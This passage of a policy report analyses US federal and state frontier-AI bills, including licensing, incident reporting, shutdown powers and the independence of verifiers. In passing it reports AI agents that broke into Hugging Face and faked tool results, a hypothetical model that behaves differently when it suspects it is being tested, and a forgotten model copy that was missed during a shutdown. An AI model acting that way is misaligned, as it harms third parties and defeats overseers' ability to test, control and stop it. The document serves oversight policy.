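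Accounts of the bill differ on what a developer must do before release. Nextgov describes a ban that lasts until the system meets safety criteria, while ObjectSecurity describes a much weaker requirement, under which the ban lasts only until the developer complies with the programme's obligations. Under that reading, a developer that handed over its model and cooperated with every test could release the model even if the results were terrible.

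The second reading fits the bill's stated purposes better. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* aims to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight", which sounds more like research than licensing. The ban also covers deployment in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would do little about a model used only inside the company.

The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include certification, licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill text published by the U.S. Senate requires those recommendations to draw on test findings on behavior such as self-replication and scheming.

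Lofgren and Eshoo complained that SB 1047 depended on tests nobody had developed properly, and doing the research first is a good answer to that. If Congress had passed the research bill that autumn, the recommendations would have arrived in autumn 2026, when members were drafting the current proposals without them.

### Three proposals from late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

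| | Sponsors | Who tests | What release depends on | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department, with third parties | Probably just taking part in the tests | Largely outside the ban |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | The July version allowed emergency orders |
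| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent verifiers | Government approval | Approval is for release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meeting government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can still block it | Tests come before internal use too |

Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presented it as a law for only a handful of the largest developers. They would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart"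 with a strong emergency power attached. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains, that power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's models, including those it uses only internally.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an Obernolte–Trahan bill with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in under eleven minutes, so the penalty would matter only if violations added up quickly.

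The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn things that visiting testers would miss. An evaluator based at OpenAI might have passed the May warnings about the agents' messages on to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI whether or not the break-in counted as a test.

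It is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and could require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs such as training compute would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capability growth would be much harder because it needs a measure that rises smoothly. No model beat AISI's Zero Energy network before GPT-6 Astra, so using it as the measure would have shown no progress and then a sudden jump.

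The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

### How dangerous a model has to be

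A power to block dangerous models depends heavily on the definition of "dangerous". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a standard that leaves much to the Secretary's judgment.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had given members of Congress a much more specific draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators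 would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's wording would probably force a government bound by it to allow the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and wait for better evidence. The model's success on Zero Energy makes a very expensive cyberattack foreseeable, at least if someone obtains the model without its safeguards. But before release nobody has used the model to attack anything, and the developer can point to its filters.

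In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That depends on whether courts would uphold export controls on a hosted model, and it is doubtful that they would. Anthropic also has reason to want a precise threshold, because it lost two models to an order with no published standard. Still, dropping the word "imminent" for decisions before release would keep the threshold precise and let the government act on a test result.

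Definitions also take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022 and that a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition four years later.

### One model under the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, an independent verification organisation would have to evaluate a newly trained model, and the company couldn't release it until the government approved.

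The decision is easy if Heron's results are clearly good or bad. But suppose Heron fails most of the tasks related to making a pathogen until the final week, when the testers improve their prompts and its score rises sharply. It does nothing wrong in behaviour tests, but in nine runs out of ten its reasoning includes a remark that it may be in a test. An honest verifier would report that Heron could be safe or dangerous, and that another month of work might not be enough to determine which.

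Because release requires approval, this doubt keeps Heron off the market. The company can pay for more tests, or offer to start with stronger filters and fewer customers. It can also give up on selling Heron and use it internally to write code, which doesn't require approval. A licensing rule that covers only release could leave the models whose safety is most in doubt in use inside the companies that built them.

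American drug law once had the opposite default. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She couldn't prove it was dangerous, but she kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. Doctors in Europe then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

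The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed is closer to the 1938 rule. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Heron would go on sale under this framework with the same test results that kept it off the market under the MONITOR Act.

### The models a licence would wrongly block

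A strict default also blocks safe models. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that the tests flag 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would then block

0.8 × 5 = 4 dangerous models

0.1 × 95 = 9.5 safe models

About 70% of the blocked models would be safe, and one dangerous model would still get through. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous models are rare and the tests are mediocre.

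Licensing could still be worthwhile. The regulator blocks 9.5 safe models to stop 4 dangerous ones, so licensing does more good than harm if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times the loss from withholding a safe one. That is clearly true for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but not for one that might write convincing spam. This is a reason to limit licensing to catastrophic risks and to fund better tests, since halving the false alarms would halve the loss from withholding safe models.

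### Medicines, aircraft and AI

People who favour approval before release often cite medicines and aircraft, where regulators have much better tests than they do for AI and the standard for passing is clear. An aircraft maker must show that a new airliner's structure can go three seconds without failing under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A drug company normally compares its product with a placebo or an existing treatment in separate groups of patients, and agrees in advance on what counts as success.

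A pill also has the same chemistry after approval as it had in trials. A frontier model, by contrast, may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested, and customers add tools and instructions that no tester saw.

The early history of drug regulation makes the comparison more encouraging. In 1962 Congress required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the FDA did not define this in regulations until 1970. The legal duty came first and gave companies a reason to develop the methods. AI testing might improve in the same way, but models change much faster than drugs did, and a great many could be approved using a poor test over a similar eight-year gap.

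Aviation also shows the risk of leaving the checks to the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

### Who would do the testing, and how quickly

A regulator that can't keep up will either delay everyone or approve models without looking at them properly. Suppose that six companies each submit a new model every two months, which makes 36 a year. A team that needs 30 days for each model can handle about 12 a year, so the government needs three teams. If a quarter of the results are inconclusive and need another 30 days, the work rises to the equivalent of 45 reviews:

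36 × 1.25 / 12 = 3.75

That takes four teams, each with specialists in hacking, biology and model behaviour. A government can afford this, but it would have to compete for staff with AI companies, which pay such people extremely well. Someone must also keep designing new tests as models beat the old ones.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would ease this burden by relying on independent verifiers, but someone has to choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That rule would stop developers from paying for a favorable result, but they could still hire a more lenient firm next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Having that body also assign evaluators to developers would help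 further, because strict evaluators wouldn't lose customers.

Large companies could gain from licensing even if they don't influence the regulator, because the cost of an application is small for OpenAI but may be ruinous for a start-up. Covering only the largest developers mostly avoids this, though a growing company would still face the whole burden when it first reaches the size threshold. Industry critics quoted by the Washington Examiner object to audits and data-sharing even when the rules cover only the largest developers.

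Secrecy is hard to avoid because a published test of bioweapons knowledge would help people who want such weapons, and developers could train their models to pass it. But a secret test is difficult for a company to challenge. A regulator could publish its methods and passing marks, keep the test questions secret, and let a judge or a cleared expert examine them if a company appeals.

A 30-day review would use up about a third of the 93-day lead that the best closed models had over the best open-weight model in early December. That would hurt American companies, particularly if a Chinese developer published a similar model in the meantime. It would also delay defenders who want to find weaknesses in their own software. But a developer could submit its model while it finishes its own tests and prepares for launch, so most reviews needn't add the full 30 days. A month seems reasonable for a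 model with catastrophic potential, given that drug applications take months.

### Prospects from January 2027

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills got through committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their bill, according to Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

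Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses, which should make hearings and committee votes much easier to get. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and the natural choice to chair it, set out six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has joined more than a dozen other organizations in asking the Senate for binding standards and for independent tests before both internal and external deployment.

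Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and President Trump would have to sign any bill that passed. So far his administration has preferred voluntary commitments backed by export controls. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The other two bills have none, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, a Republican.

The main obstacle may be disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Obernolte has long wanted federal rules to replace state ones, and the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power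 to block models with an override of state AI laws. Dropping the override pleases most safety groups but gives Republicans and the industry less reason to agree.

A compromise might restore a narrow override in exchange for stronger federal powers. LawAI recommended roughly that for an earlier Obernolte–Trahan bill, calling it an excellent first step. Audits, incident reports and an emergency power to stop a model seem more likely to pass than full licensing, because Republicans have already sponsored a bill with all three. The administration might accept an emergency power, since it has already stopped two models and a statute would give it firmer legal ground than export controls.

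## State laws in California and New York since the veto

California and New York passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still drafting its bills. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. In 2026 California began moving towards stricter rules.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

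A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The developer has to explain in the framework how it identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

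When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside testers. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's open-records law.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests or passing scores. A developer breaks the law if it skips the thorough testing it promised in its safety framework, but it may comply by promising little and doing little. A cautious company lawyer would therefore keep the framework vague.

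An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, so a court deciding such a case would have to interpret the company's own rules.

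### Which incidents a developer must report

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the near-final bill (2025). On July 20, 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a report under the 15-day deadline would have been due by August 4.

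It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in. The July 2025 version of the bill counted a loss of control that caused "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final law dropped the words about money and property, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results, but METR found only small and obvious trials. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, a much narrower exclusion than the AI Kill Switch Act's, which covers all structured testing. ExploitGym tested hacking, so this exclusion probably wouldn't have applied.

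In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the things California still had to do. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage critical safety risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report one internally. That channel might help in cases like the July 5 incident, where what one OpenAI team saw in May never reached the leaders handling the response. But most employees aren't covered and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

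### No duty to have a switch

SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their own models. The July 2025 amendments would have made developers disclose whether they kept that ability, but the enacted law omits that requirement. A developer's framework must cover how it responds to critical safety incidents. Most companies will presumably mention shutting a model down, and those that do are legally bound to follow what they wrote.

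The legislature also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits, which would have helped to check such promises. The July version of the bill would have started the audits in 2030, to give the auditing profession time to grow. The final law only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can act over a missing report before any harm occurs.

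### What happened to New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This resembled SB 1047's ban on release, but the bill imposed no shutdown duty. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* notes that an earlier version also required independent audits.

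Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in 2026, removed the ban on dangerous releases and replaced much of the text with language from SB 53.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to be able to shut down | No | No | No |
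| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Never | January 1, 2027 |

The ban would have been hard to enforce before a release, because the state would have had to rely mostly on the developer's own test results to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. It might have mattered more after a release, and the threat of a lawsuit might have made a company with ambiguous results wait. New York now has no such ban, and a developer that publishes alarming results and releases the model anyway may have complied with both states' laws.

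New York did keep a shorter reporting deadline and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department has examined banks for decades and is used to reading confidential documents that companies are reluctant to share. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident. The state's central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

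In an ordinary negligence case, a court considers whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. Foreseeability also matters in a public nuisance case, in which a state sues over a danger to the community. Neither kind of case depends on a special AI law. The evidence for foreseeability looks strong, because OpenAI had several warnings between May and early July and resumed its hacking tests anyway. OpenAI can reply that its agents used flaws nobody had known about.

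SB 53 would be a narrower basis for the case than California's unfair competition law, because the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework, misled the public or failed to report something the law covers. The unfair competition law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation for business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Nonprofits including Public Citizen relied on the state's unfair-practices law four days earlier, when they sued five AI developers to stop work on the most advanced models.

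If the state won, the most useful result might be an injunction requiring the isolated test environments, live monitoring and automatic stops that SB 53 doesn't specify. But an injunction would probably take years, bind only OpenAI and reflect what the parties knew about a test from 2026. Legislation could require these measures of every large developer at once.

### Two laws about who checks

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside review of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state process for certifying independent verification organizations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend how to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

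Auditors and verifiers do different jobs. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework, and a verifier might still conclude that those tests were too easy. SB 813 provides for certified verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them.

The state will need time to get either system working. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verifiers and until December 1, 2027 to set up the system for auditors. Verifiers must then apply and get certified before they can start work.

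The order also gave the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. It directed the agency to consider whether large developers should have verifiers embedded on site, whether somebody should independently verify their frameworks and risk assessments, and whether they should have to build a "kill switch", with a verifier continually checking that it works. The agency also had to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover the recent loss-of-control incidents, which suggests that the governor's office also doubted whether the existing definition did.

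Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom objected at the time that the bill lacked an empirical basis. His order cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons.

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

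The agency's report came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

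State standards would fix SB 53's biggest weakness, since a company could no longer satisfy the law by promising little. They also go further than the September order, which raised the possibility that verifiers would decide which standards were adequate. If verifiers both set the standard and judge whether a company meets it, the company can look for a lenient verifier.

Individual tests go out of date quickly, so the standards would last longer if they regulated how companies test. For instance, they could require passing marks set in advance, a minimum effort to draw out a model's capabilities, and an isolated environment for dangerous tests.

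Independent testing during training would fill a gap in most of the other laws and bills, as long as the legislature covers models that a company never sells, such as the research model in the July attack.

SB 53 also uses a revenue threshold to decide which companies count as large, so a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would be exempt from most of the duties. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to qualify a company, whatever its revenue. Its comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of exclusively favourable reactions chosen by the governor's office.

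### How the shutdown power would work

The proposal would require each company to have an independently verified containment protocol for shutting down its models. Separately, the state could order a shutdown. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

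A refusal trigger is itself a safeguard, because it lets the company act first, and the company will usually know best which processes to stop. It would have fit the June case reasonably well, since Anthropic declined a spoken request to withdraw Fable 5. The state would still have needed to show that a narrow bypass was an emergency.

It fits the July case badly, because OpenAI didn't know for days that it needed to stop its agents and never refused to stop them. Verification would have been more useful. If an inspector had asked OpenAI in June to list every running copy of its research models, and then to stop one family of them as a drill, the inspector might have found a forgotten copy like the one the company missed in July.

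Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the kill-switch recommendations to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, also points to a power to require corrective action. An official with that power could make a company repair a leaking test environment without shutting down its commercial models, which would avoid most of the damage the June order caused.

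A statute still has to settle details that the federal bill leaves open, such as when an order expires. A refusal trigger also needs a deadline, after which the state can treat a company's delay as a refusal even if the company has promised to look into the problem.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". On December 7, legislators introduced two bills based on the report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews and endorses in *RTFB*. AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would put evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and create an emergency shutdown power. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing that companies can devote to AI research and development and delay the use of new models for that work.

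AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure. The 400-billion-parameter model from the start of this report, which used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall under California law for the first time. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, which improves their chances. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

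### Who pays the verifier

Bullock notes that the November report leaves the legislature to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them. These decisions may determine whether verification works at all, and another field has good experimental evidence on both.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared this system with a reformed one. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

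For randomly chosen factories, the researchers changed four things together. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people repeat some of their measurements, and later paid them more for accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories cut their pollution.

California could copy most of this by charging developers a fee, assigning verifiers itself and paying them from the pooled money. Repeat measurements would be harder because a second team evaluating a frontier model would need the same expertise, access and weeks of work as the first, whereas a second team can measure a chimney the next day. There may also be too few verifiers to assign at random.

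Verifiers are also hard to keep independent because the same few people move between the companies, the state and the research groups. Of the people who worked on Singer and colleagues' report, Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball for OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state needs people who know how the companies work. But a verifier who hopes for a job at a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would make verification a less attractive career.

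Embedded evaluators can also grow too close to the company. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis. Rotating evaluators every year or two would limit this, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

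### What a verifier needs to see

The access a verifier needs depends on which of the company's statements it is checking.

| What the company says | What a verifier needs | What it could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model as we promised" | Complete test records and the version with the fewest safeguards | Scores and passing marks, without the questions |
| "We can shut it down" | A list of every running copy and permission to run a drill | How long the stop took and how many copies were missed |
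| "Our models aren't speeding up our research dangerously" | Internal research records and data on how staff use the models | An estimate of the speed-up and its uncertainty |

Access through the public programming interface isn't enough to verify any of these. The second row is the easiest to verify because a drill has a clear result, the verifier can time it, and publishing the time reveals few company secrets. Surprisingly, no law yet requires such a drill for frontier models.

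The third row is the hardest, and a cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on it. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best example so far.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

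If that is right, it affects any law that requires reports or updates at fixed intervals. A report every three months now covers about as much progress as a report every six months would have before, and California's annual update of a safety framework covers about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a description of exactly how AI makes a laboratory's research faster would help every competitor, including those that take fewer precautions. But the same details are also valuable trade secrets, and no outsider can tell which of the two reasons led Anthropic to make a particular redaction.

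The assessment still achieved something that Anthropic's own disclosure had not, because METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and it was able to publish that criticism. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence on the announcement, but doesn't prove it.

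Readers outside Anthropic had mainly a conclusion and METR's reputation for care to go on. They couldn't repeat the calculation or check it for mistakes. METR's researchers are good, but relying on one trusted group is fragile, especially when that group needs the company's permission to come back.

SB 53 already has part of a remedy. When a developer redacts a document the law requires, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature could extend this rule to verifiers' reports and require the developer to give the unredacted version to the state. A second verifier, chosen by the state and bound to secrecy, could then check the first verifier's reasoning. If the developer and the verifier disagreed about a redaction, an official could decide.

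This would move a very valuable secret into a government office, where spies or hackers might find it. For the most sensitive material, officials could read the evidence at the company and take away only their notes. In either case, the public would know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, as it nearly did for AI in 2025. Government Technology reported that June that President Trump's main spending bill contained a moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed a ten-year version, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

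In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. That is harder when Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Voluntary agreements with companies generally don't displace state law.

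A free speech challenge to SB 53 may have a better chance. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably couldn't force social media companies to publish reports on how they moderate controversial content. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk also compels speech. The state would answer that test results and incident reports are mostly facts about a product, which companies in many industries have to disclose. Requirements for shutdown drills and embedded evaluators would be less vulnerable to this objection because they regulate what a company does.

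California would probably have to exempt federal users from any order to shut down a model. States generally can't interfere with federal operations, and the June presidential memorandum opposed letting any company disable AI that the military depends on. With that exemption, the model would keep running for some of its most consequential uses.

### How far a state's power reaches

California is better placed than any other state to regulate frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A court in San Francisco can order OpenAI to shut down a model running on a server in Texas, since the order binds the company wherever its machines are.

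California's main power over developers based elsewhere is its control over what is sold in the state. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all of the pigs lived in other states. By the same reasoning, California could probably ban the sale of an untested model to Californians. It would find it much harder to defend an order that SpaceX, which is based in Texas, stop running a model for customers in Florida. Moonshot AI could ignore such an order, and copies of its published models would keep running inside California.

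A company could also leave California, but a frontier developer that moved its headquarters would lose many of its researchers and would still have to follow California's rules to keep its customers there. If New York and Illinois adopted the same standards, it would gain even less by moving.

Expertise is probably the tighter constraint in the short term. The Office of Emergency Services normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduces the four advisers to the November report, who are mostly specialists in technology policy and governance and had less than eight weeks to help. That was enough to decide what a law should require, but judging whether a particular model is about to become dangerous takes people who test models all the time. Mowshowitz's review lists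 a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center among the provisions of AB 1. To be useful, the center would have to hire some of the same people that the companies, the verifiers, CAISI and the EU's AI Office are trying to recruit.
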